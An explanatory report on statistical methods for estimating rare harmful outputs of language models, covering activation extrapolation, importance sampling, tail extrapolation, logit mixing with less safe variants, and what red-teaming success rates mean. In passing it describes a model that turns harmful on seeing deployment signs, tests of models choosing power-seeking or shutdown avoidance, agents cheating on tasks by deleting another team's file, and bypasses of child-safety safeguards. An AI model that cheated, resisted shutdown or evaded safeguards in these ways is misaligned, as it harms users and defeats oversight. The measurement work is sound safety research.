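Activation extrapolation works without a triggering prompt. It records the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates the probability that activations drawn from that distribution would produce the event.

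The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token. A more elaborate one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 real samples yield 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

Suppose the target appears only when both parts take unusual values, each with a probability of one in 30,000. The real sample would probably contain each value about twice, but never together. The synthetic sample would contain the combination about four or five times, giving an estimate near one in a billion. This estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. It is too low if the unusual values tend to occur together and too high if they tend to exclude each other.

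Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by dividing the true probability by the estimate and calculating

ratio − ln(ratio) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores zero, and underestimates cost more than overestimates. These are the averages over the eight kinds of prompt:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
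| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The top row stands in for direct sampling. Importance sampling did best, and MHIS had the advantage on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even so, a score of 1.48 corresponds to every estimate being 11 times too high, or nearly four times too low.

### Why ARC prefers the method that lost

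ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that ARC is more interested in activation extrapolation despite these results. Importance sampling over prompts is essentially weighted red-teaming, so it fails whenever the search for a bad prompt fails. ARC's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a random-looking 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

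The worry behind this example is a model that behaves well in training but produces harmful outputs when a prompt contains signs that it has been deployed. A search for bad prompts might never find those signs, but an estimate based on activations might still reveal the risk. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate came from importance sampling, this would amount to adversarial training, which trains the model on bad prompts that a search has already found.

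This is still largely unproven. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but levelled off below the importance sampling methods, which suggests that the independence assumption is the problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a later ARC project, avoids sampling and is more efficient, but only for simple, untrained networks.

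### Does the ranking hold up?

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran Wu and Hilton's comparison on the same models, prompts and range of probabilities. Estimates of zero would have had an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu objected to this because nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They instead designed a loss that stays finite at zero and can be set to penalise underestimates more or less heavily. They also fixed a bug in QLD that had made it look worse.

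The paper's own method, GA-AMLS, starts with 2,000 activation samples and ranks them by how close the target token comes to having the highest score. It discards the bottom 60%, copies the rest, and changes each copy at random without letting it fall below the cutoff. Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

The average losses for the four-layer model were:

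| Method | Over- and underestimates penalised about equally | Underestimates penalised more |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 28 | 4,547 |

The right-hand column uses nearly the same loss as the original study, but without the fitted adjustment, and the ranking of the three older methods changes completely. Importance sampling does badly because it often returns zero, which this loss penalizes harshly. A sensible evaluator would take a zero to mean only that the probability is below some bound. QLD beats GA-AMLS in that column because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, though a developer who most fears missing a catastrophe might accept that bias.

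GA-AMLS also requires a lot of computation. On the two-layer model, it used over 100 times as much arithmetic per token as ITGIS, or about as much as running the model on 7 million prompts. Directly sampling that many prompts would produce about 70 cases of a one-in-100,000 event and seven of a one-in-a-million event, so GA-AMLS saves computation only for rarer events. For a one-in-a-billion event, direct sampling would need a billion prompts to produce one case on average.

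For such rare events, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. GA-AMLS normally assumes that extreme activations are more common than a bell curve would imply. In a test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low under this assumption, compared with 11 under a bell curve. Ordinary samples can't show which assumption is right, because they contain almost no extreme activations. The measured frequencies used to check the estimates are also uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable targets, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD under the roughly symmetric loss.

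### Larger models and whole replies

Defining the event as a single token is a serious limitation, since a filter could block a dangerous token. Two other projects in 2026 judged complete answers from larger models, though the events they studied were much more likely.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used school maths problems with blanks for names and numbers. Each problem had about 100,000 equally likely versions, so the weights were easy to calculate. Failures clustered strongly; in one problem about juggling balls, 82% of failures by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

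The method tries random versions, makes the values that appear in failures more common, and repeats this ten times. It then mixes in a fixed share of ordinary versions. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which limits the error when the proposal misses a kind of failure.

For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, the method needed 156 times fewer test questions than direct sampling. But most gains were less than tenfold, and there was almost no gain where failures were spread out. The 156-fold gain also depended on counting a failure only when the majority of 16 answers was wrong. With four answers, the gain on the same problem was 1.06-fold. The researchers had stored 16 to 40 answers to every version in advance and calculated the true rate from those. The smallest rates they measured precisely were around one in 10,000.

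*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduces RareTrap, which needs only a model's replies, so it works through an API. It draws 200 random numbers and uses a small separate model to turn them into a 40-token prompt. After sending 1,000 prompts, it keeps the 100 with the most extreme replies, creates 900 variations whose replies are at least as extreme as the cutoff, and repeats. Each completed round multiplies the estimate by 0.1.

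The study tested ten open-weight models for extreme repetition and for replies of at least 20,000 tokens. It tested two commercial models for length only. Using 3,700 prompts, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort produces an overlong reply to about 3 in 10,000 such prompts. A direct sample of 3,700 would contain about one case. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. In most of GPT-5.4's overlong replies, hidden reasoning used up the entire allowance, so the user would have received no text.

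The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings, and each time RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered. They also warn that the results don't estimate prevalence in deployment. The results depend on the prompts used, and the probability of a repetitive reply from Qwen3.8-27B was 5% with one prompt-making model and 0.09% with another.

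### Real prompts have no formula

To apply importance sampling to real traffic, an evaluator would have to divide each prompt's probability in that traffic by its probability under the proposal distribution. Nobody knows the probability in real traffic, and evaluators can't estimate it for most long conversations by counting them in the logs, because each occurs only once.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the prompt distribution. This model would assign every prompt a probability, but the resulting estimate would apply to its imitation of deployment traffic rather than the real traffic. The imitation would probably be least accurate for rare and dangerous prompts.

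They also suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible prompt some probability, which could provide an upper bound on the real rate. If every real prompt is at least a thousandth as likely under the wide distribution as in deployment, the real rate is at most 1,000 times the rate under the wide distribution. To show that the real rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would then have to show that the rate under the wide distribution is below one in a billion. For long conversations, the two distributions could differ by far more than a factor of 1,000.

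Activation extrapolation avoids this problem because it needs only a sample of prompts, not their probabilities. ARC notes that QLD would work on other kinds of prompts in its current form. The event would still have to be a single token, but that token could be a judge's "yes" to the question of whether a reply breaks a rule. None of these studies tested QLD this way, and its errors on much simpler events are a reason for caution.

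### Sampling logged prompts by risk

A developer with logs has a more practical option. It can choose how often to select each logged prompt, so it knows the selection probabilities exactly even though it doesn't know how likely anyone was to write the prompt. It can sort the prompts into groups by risk score, much as Pinterest steers its sample, and take more from the risky groups. The overall rate is then

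R = Σ W · (rate of harmful replies in the group), summed over the groups,

where W is each group's share of traffic.

In the earlier case, one prompt in 100,000 has a one-in-ten chance of producing a harmful reply and the rest have none. If the score places all the dangerous prompts in the riskiest 0.1% of traffic, one reply in 1,000 in that group is harmful, and a sample of 50,000 replies from the group contains about 50 harmful ones. The estimated overall rate is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. Random sampling would need about 50 million replies to match that precision.

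However, the developer doesn't know that the other 99.9% of traffic is safe. If it also checks 50,000 replies from there and finds nothing harmful, the rule of three means the rate could still be as high as 60 per million, which is 60 times the estimate. Lowering that bound to one per million takes about 3 million replies with no harmful ones among them. The risk score reduces the number of replies needed to measure the dangers it detects, but not the number needed to rule out others.

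The logs also contain only what people have already asked, in the products that the sample covers. Williams and colleagues, for instance, had to leave out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons. If a new feature brings in 1% of next month's traffic and one in 1,000 of its replies is harmful, it adds 10 harmful replies per million to the overall rate, ten times the estimate in the example. As with the video requests described earlier, the developer can't learn this from old logs. It can write test prompts for the feature, but until people start using the feature, it has to guess how common each kind of prompt will be.

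## Can rare failures be extrapolated from common ones?

A test of 1,000 prompts will usually miss a dangerous prompt that people send one time in a million, but it shows how likely the riskiest of the 1,000 are to cause a failure. If the highest risk rises steadily as the test grows, a developer can extend that trend to a million prompts. Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, proposed this method in February 2025. A later method extends a trend from a less safe version of a model, which fails often, to the version the developer wants to release. Both methods start from measured failure probabilities, while activation extrapolation starts from a model's internal numbers.

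### How the highest risk grows

Jones and colleagues estimate the per-prompt risk p of each test prompt and convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.

Riskier prompts get higher scores. A risk of one in 1,000 scores −1.93, and a risk of 10% scores −0.83. The method assumes that, among the riskiest prompts, the share scoring above any level s follows

log(share) = a·s + b, where a is negative.

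The riskiest of n prompts typically sits near the level that a share 1/n of prompts exceeds. Substituting 1/n for the share and converting the score back to a risk gives

−log(largest risk) = C · n^(−c), where c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

This is a power law, so each hundredfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log(largest risk) by the same factor. If this value is 8 at 100 prompts and 6 at 10,000, the factor is 0.75, which gives 4.5 at a million. The last column of the table shows a different rule, under which each hundredfold increase subtracts 2.

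| Prompts | −log(largest risk), power law | Largest risk, power law | Largest risk, subtracting 2 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 1 million | 4.5 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 100 million | 3.4 | 3.4% | 14% |
| 10 billion | 2.5 | 8% | 100% |

Both rules fit the two measured values perfectly and still roughly agree at a million prompts. At 10 billion prompts, which is less than a week of ChatGPT traffic, one predicts that the worst prompt succeeds 8% of the time, and the other predicts that it always succeeds.

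The argument for the power law comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions, depending on the shape of the tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) distinguishes heavy, roughly exponential and bounded tails. Roughly exponential tails lead to the Gumbel distribution, and far out in a Gumbel distribution the log of the share above s is nearly linear in s.

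Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel distribution because of an analogy with training, which they offer as intuition rather than proof. As developers use more computing power to train a model, its average −log probability for the correct text falls as a power law, and searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation.

Even a Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range that matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the line fails for normal, log-normal, Pareto and bounded tails. The maxima of normal draws, for example, approach a Gumbel distribution, but the normal tail keeps getting steeper. A line through the levels that one in 100 and one in 1,000 normal draws exceed can be extended to predict the level that one in 100,000 exceed. Only about one in 500,000 draws actually exceed the predicted level, so the forecast frequency is about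 five times too high.

The fit uses only the ten highest scores. These are the top 1% in a test of 1,000 prompts but the top 10% in a test of 100, and the top 10% may not behave like the extreme tail.

### Three quantities from one line

The worst-prompt risk is the highest per-prompt risk among the n prompts that people send after release. The formula gives only a typical value for it, because the worst prompt would differ in another million prompts. Even if the line in the example were exactly right, the worst of a million prompts would, nine times out of ten, have a risk between about 0.8% and 2.4%.

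The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose risk exceeds some threshold. To forecast it, the evaluator finds the number of prompts, n, at which the largest risk reaches the threshold and takes 1/n. In the example, about one prompt in 690,000 has a risk above 1%.

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when each of n prompts gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

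Jones and colleagues simulate it by drawing most of the risks from the measured ones and the most extreme from the line.

None of these is the overall rate R, but averaging the same mix of measured and forecast risks would estimate R for traffic made up of similar prompts.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments concerned instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts that tried to obtain the information. Jones and colleagues measured the risk of each prompt for two Claude models and their base models (the versions before safety training). From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the risk of the worst prompt among as many as 90,000 and the aggregate risk across as many as 500,000. The longest forecast of the worst prompt covered a 900-fold increase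 in the number of prompts.

A second set of experiments tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered 107 multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant. The risk was the probability that it picked the misaligned answer.

The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so the typical prompts determine its tail. The table converts average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors:

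| Forecast | Error, ten highest scores | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst prompt | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Dangerous substances, frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Dangerous substances, aggregate risk | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned actions, worst prompt | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned actions, frequency | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

The line beat the baseline every time, but a 47-fold average error is large. For the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 did better, with 86% within a factor of ten. The average absolute error was below 2 percentage points, so many of the large misses probably involved tiny probabilities.

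The probabilities were tiny because most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one exact sentence containing the dangerous fact. This chance can be calculated without generating any replies, but it leaves out other wordings that would be just as useful to a real user. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing this proxy with their importance sampling estimates.

Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 replies per prompt and counting those that contained a key ingredient or technique. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that no new prompt would be worse than the worst one already tested. The test covered at most 10,000 prompts. Its keyword rule would also count a reply as harmful if it named an ingredient only to warn against it.

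In their summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues report a worst-prompt error of 5 percentage points for misaligned actions, against 12 for the baseline. A forecast is most useful when no test prompt has yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one, and in those cases the advantage was much smaller, with an error of 14 points against 18 for the baseline.

The forecasts of worst-prompt risk for dangerous substances were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Even a perfect line would have been too low about 63% of the time, because that is how often the worst of n prompts exceeds the level that one prompt in n exceeds on average. The line therefore tends to overestimate risk, which is the better error for a safety test. In a separate experiment on how to divide a red-teaming budget, the overestimate grew as the forecast extended further, as it would if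 the true tail steepened like a normal distribution's.

### Mixing in a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation estimates how often one prompt produces a harmful output. Reichherzer and colleagues trace it to work that Pernice and Aranguri published in May 2026. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. The method runs the target model alongside a less safe variant and samples each token from the mixed scores

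α · (target's logit) + (1 − α) · (variant's logit).

The mixture ranges from the less safe variant at α = 0 to the target at α = 1. The evaluator measures the failure rate at several mixtures where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, and extends a straight line to α = 1.

The line makes sense if the outcome depends on a single token, such as the one that begins a refusal. The log odds between two tokens change by exactly the same amount for each equal step in α. When a probability is small, its logarithm nearly equals its log odds, so the log failure rate also falls in a nearly straight line. The line bends near the top because no rate can exceed 100%, so Pernice and Aranguri fit only mixtures that fail less than half the time. For longer replies, which depend on many tokens, they observed the straight line but can't derive it.

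Suppose 20% of replies are harmful at α = 0.4 and 2% at α = 0.6. If the rate keeps falling tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, it will be 0.02% at α = 1. With 1,000 replies at each mixture, the evaluator would see about 200 and 20 harmful ones, whereas 2,000 replies sampled directly from the target would probably include none. But extrapolating magnifies sampling error. The rate at α = 0.6 has a standard error of 22%, and the effect of that error triples by α = 1, so the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of about two even if the line is straight.

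Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant with its tendency to refuse removed. They took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which ones it would grant at least once in 100,000 replies. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling to rank the requests equally well. This saving applies only to ranking and doesn't show how close the estimated rates were to the true ones.

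The method also outperformed importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe variant as the proposal distribution and omitted the tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked estimated rates against direct counts. They used versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code, and counted insecure or otherwise faulty code as a failure. In their opening example, a line through four mixtures came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts using 87 times fewer replies. They attribute this result partly to luck. Over 32 test cases, the four-point line was off by a median factor of 2.1.

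Their own method, ALE, needs only one mixture. It uses token probabilities to calculate how quickly each harmful reply's probability changes with the mixture, then averages these rates to estimate the slope of the line. With the same number of judged replies, ALE cut the median error to a factor of 1.35. In a wider set of 41 cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three.

In a task about fetching web addresses, the chosen mixture failed in 698 of 1,024 replies. The line had already begun to curve at that failure rate, and the estimates for two versions of the model would have been 11 and 71 times too high. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the replies fail, but Reichherzer and colleagues added that rule after they had the direct counts for this task.

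In another task, converting a data file, the estimate was too low by a factor of eight. In all eight failures in the direct count, the code used a safe function to read the file but didn't handle one of the function's errors, a kind of failure that the mixtures rarely produced. For an earlier version of the model whose failures took the same form, the estimate was only 14% too low. An accurate estimate therefore doesn't prove that the method has found the right failures.

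### What breaks the trend

All these methods assume that the pattern in the measured range continues beyond it. It may not if rarer prompts cause a different kind of failure. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is in a rare language in which the model complies 30% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one, but a million prompts would include about 20. In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst prompt would be 1.1%, while the true probability would be at least 30%.

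A mixture of models has the same weakness. Suppose the target fails in an obvious way once in a million replies and in a subtle way once in 100,000, and the less safe variant makes only the obvious failure more common. The extrapolated line would give an estimate of about one in a million, which is one-eleventh of the true rate.

Changing the source of the prompts can alter both the height and the slope of the line. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and didn't study the effect of changing it. But in one of their comparisons, with the same target, the worst prompt became dangerous faster when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts than when Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts, so their thousandth prompt isn't a random draw from the same source as their first.

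Safeguards can make the risk jump instead of rising gradually. Suppose a filter catches every harmful reply in the first 100,000 words of a conversation and then stops working. Shorter test conversations would all have zero risk, leaving no trend to extend, but longer ones could carry the model's full unfiltered risk. A forecast can also be too high. If the product blocks the most dangerous prompts before they reach the model, a line fitted without that block will include failures that the product would prevent.

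### What held-out data can check

A developer with 100,000 test prompts can fit the line to 1,000 of them and check whether it predicts the highest scores among the rest. Repeating this with different subsets shows how much the forecast depends on which ten prompts happened to score highest. If the forecasts are accurate over that hundredfold range, extending the line another hundredfold, to 10 million prompts, becomes more plausible but remains untested.

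How the developer divides the prompts also matters. Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-prompt risk among the other 70%. Their predictions were accurate, but they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both sets. They also used the measured distribution without fitting a tail, and this method can't predict any risk above the highest one in the sample. A harder test would hold out whole topics, languages or groups of users, since a new kind of failure would probably come from one of these.

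The developer can also check the shape of the tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* recommends testing how well the fitted curve matches the data and whether the result changes with the cutoff for what counts as the tail. The paper's shape parameter is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential one and negative for a bounded one. When the parameter is near zero, the standard error of its usual estimate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of observations in the tail. With ten observations, the 95% interval would run from roughly −0.6 to +0.6, which is too wide to distinguish the three types. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would take nearly 400 observations.

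For mixed models, the evaluator can do the equivalent check by measuring the rate of harmful replies in a mixture closer to the target and comparing it with the rate the line predicts. The evaluator should also read the harmful replies. If their form changes as the mixture approaches the target, extending a straight line through the earlier rates may estimate the wrong kind of failure.

Some gaps remain no matter how many prompts the developer tests. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) studies how a few attempts per task are used to predict success over many attempts. If a model solves a task one time in 500, 16 attempts will show no success 97% of the time, so the task looks almost the same as an impossible one. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 86%.

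Singh and Singh prove that testing more tasks generally can't make up for having few attempts at each one when predicting the results of many attempts, unless we assume how success rates are distributed. In public results on maths and coding problems, with 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. The same reasoning applies to a safety test that tries each harmful request 16 times to predict what a user could get in 1,000 tries.

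### Why a larger sample may not help

Importance sampling is unbiased as long as its proposal can produce every harmful reply, whether or not the failure rate follows a straight line. Extrapolation can be wrong even with a very large sample, because its estimate converges on the value at the end of the fitted line, which is the true risk only if the line is right.

Reichherzer and colleagues divide the error in the logarithm of an extrapolated rate into three parts: the error in the measured rate, the error in the slope multiplied by the distance to the target, and the effect of any curvature in the trend over that distance. Sampling more replies shrinks the first two but not the third, which can grow with the square of the distance. The fitting method can also add bias. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one earlier method consistently underestimates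 success probabilities because it groups the smaller ones into wider bins.

In a single run, though, importance sampling can do much worse than extrapolation. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, the failures from the mixed models included none of the failing programs found in the direct count. Importance sampling gave estimates 60 to 80 times too low, while extrapolation was only 31% too high. When the mixed models reproduced nearly all the target model's failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate.

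An evaluator can't know in advance which situation applies, because finding out requires the large direct count that both methods are meant to avoid. ALE therefore calculates both estimates from the same replies, with almost no extra computation. A large gap between them suggests that the line bends or that the sample missed important failures, and is a good reason to do more direct sampling.

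## What can red-teaming say about rates?

Sampling and extrapolation both start from prompts drawn from a known source. In red-teaming, people or automated systems instead search for inputs that make a model break its rules. Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that elicit a harmful output. They can find failures that a random sample of a million conversations would miss, but their success rate doesn't measure how often harmful outputs occur in deployment, because the attempts don't come from ordinary traffic.

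### Skill, practice and persistence

Testers choose prompts they expect to work, and they often stand to win money. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for getting past the safeguards of leading models. A tester who finds a method that works has good reason to refine and reuse it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives totals for a contest held that November. The 4,508 testers sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks (successful attacks), a rate of 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 testers, about a quarter, achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance, a tester who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Most testers had none, so either they gave up early or success depended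 heavily on skill.

The contest counts each user message as an attempt. A tester who sends 19 preparatory messages and succeeds with the twentieth therefore has a success rate of 5%, even though the conversation succeeded. Counting by conversation or by tester would give much higher rates from the same logs.

### What 1.4% and 5.7% support

Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests in its benchmarks and keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. Its chemical benchmark measures how well safeguards withstand attempts to get help with chemical weapons. The score, the "chance of a break within one attempt", was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Some attacks take one message and others several, so an attempt may be a whole exchange.

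Based on the scores, Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards appear to fail about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's against this set of attacks. The reliability of that comparison depends on the number of attempts. With 1,000 independent attempts per model, Neon would have 57 breaks and Astra 14, a gap far too large to be due to chance. GPT-6.2 Sol would have 23, which would not be clearly different from Astra's 14.

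Neither score measures how often chemistry questions, or even real requests for weapons help, get a harmful reply. The scores are also averages, so they don't show how much success varies from one attack to another. If every attack on a given model is equally likely to work, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about half the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon, so the fourfold gap would shrink to less than twofold. If a few attacks always work and the rest never do, anyone who learned a working attack would need only one attempt.

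A different set of attacks can give a very different number. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 62% of the time and those of Anthropic's model 2% of the time in its *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026). The Gemini figure is about eleven times Neon's score for chemical weapons. The two tests used different topics and attacks, and probably different versions of Gemini, so their results don't conflict, but neither gives a general failure rate for Gemini.

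Gray Swan's reward-hacking score has a similar weighting problem, even though the agents get ordinary tasks and nobody attacks them. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a file that another team was using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. A model would get that score if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or in 8% of the runs in every scenario. In the first case, its rate in real use could be close to zero or very high, depending on how often people gave it tasks like those two.

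### Testing ChatGPT as a child

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, and that the figure rose to 82% with simple workarounds (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026).

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set up four accounts with the birth dates of 13-year-olds and sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged the behaviour, gave information that could enable it, or made it seem positive or normal, even if the reply also included warnings or crisis resources. They tried workarounds only on prompts that had first received a safe reply.

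The 82% is therefore a share of prompts, not of replies. About 49 of the 120 prompts produced a harmful reply on the first try, and about 49 of the remaining 71 (69%) did so after a workaround. If each of those 71 prompts got one retry, about 98 of 191 replies were harmful, or 51%. With more retries, the share would be lower. The center blurred this difference when it posted on social media that ChatGPT gave harmful advice "82% of the time with simple bypasses".

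An earlier test by the center, in 2025, found that 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful (Education Week, 2025). The test used a fixed list of 20 prompts for each invented teenager. The fall from 53% to 41% would be evidence of improvement only if both tests used the same prompts and definition of "harmful".

In PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, the center's head, Imran Ahmed, said of the 2025 test, "We wanted to test the guardrails." The newer test also does this well. If a child's account gets harmful replies to 49 of 120 prompts (41%) without any workaround, the safeguards have a serious weakness. But the center chose the prompts, so the 41% doesn't estimate how often real 13-year-olds receive such replies.

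### Common Sense Media and OpenAI's reply

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, covers more than 4,000 prompts. The institute tested ChatGPT shortly before OpenAI launched its teen mode on 18 August 2026, and repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts afterwards. Keeping the prompts fixed makes this a good test of what the launch changed. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted.

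Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that other safeguards generally kept ChatGPT from giving the testers instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 41%, because the center wrote different prompts, included drug abuse and counted much more than instructions as harmful.

The main dispute is about alerts to parents. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the overall total in its headline. Two in 450 isn't a detection rate, because nobody would expect a separate alert for every prompt.

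OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company thinks most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Linking two accounts can take several hours. If OpenAI is right, the missing alerts show a delay that parents should know about, but they don't show whether alerts work once the controls are active.

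The institute suspects instead that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what a teenager has just written, because it received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Both explanations fit the evidence, since those older accounts also had plenty of time to finish linking. Testers could distinguish between the explanations by linking new accounts, waiting until OpenAI confirmed that alerts were active, and repeating the same conversations.

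The delay can't explain the missed crisis referrals. OpenAI responded to those by pointing to larger-scale data in which ChatGPT showed hotline information to under-18s more often during the period. That increase could mean that ChatGPT recognised more crises, that more teenagers were in crisis, or that more of them saw a hotline they didn't need. A better response would be to measure recall in real use. OpenAI could have clinicians read a random sample of teenagers' conversations, decide which ones warranted a referral, and count how many of those got one.

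Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. This would be a bigger concern if the institute had rated the product safe.

### Multiplying by how often people attack

A success rate can help estimate prevalence if we also know how common the attacks are. Attacks take the place of risky prompts in the earlier formula and add q · f to the overall rate, where q is their share of messages and f is their success rate.

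If one message in 100,000 resembles the tested attack and 5% of those succeed, attacks produce one harmful output per 2 million messages. At 18 billion messages a week, that is 9,000 harmful outputs. If the share of attacks could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 10,000, the rate ranges from one in 20 million to one in 200,000, or from 900 to 90,000 harmful outputs a week.

More red-teaming would hardly narrow this range. Suppose the attack share is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction and the success rate by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares on a logarithmic scale gives a combined uncertainty of a factor of about 11. Even if red-teaming measured the success rate exactly, the uncertainty would still be a factor of ten.

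Both numbers also have to describe the same attacks. Suppose 90% of real attacks are clumsy and succeed 1% of the time, while the other 10% are skilled and succeed 40% of the time. The average success rate is 4.9%. A red team of experts would report 40%, about eight times the average, and a test with only clumsy attacks would give 1%, about a fifth of the average.

The same caution applies to the children's tests. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or planning. Multiplying this by 41% would be a mistake, because most of those messages probably don't ask for the kind of information that the Center for Countering Digital Hate requested.

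Even a correct product covers only deliberate attacks, so harmful replies to ordinary prompts need a separate estimate.

### Why monitoring undercounts skilled attackers

A developer could estimate the share of messages that are attacks by running a classifier on a random sample and having people check some of the flagged and unflagged messages. Without these checks, the estimate could be far too high, because false alarms can far outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare.

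Skilled attackers are harder to count because a message that gets past the model's safeguards may also look harmless to the classifier. These attackers may also be outside the sampling frame.

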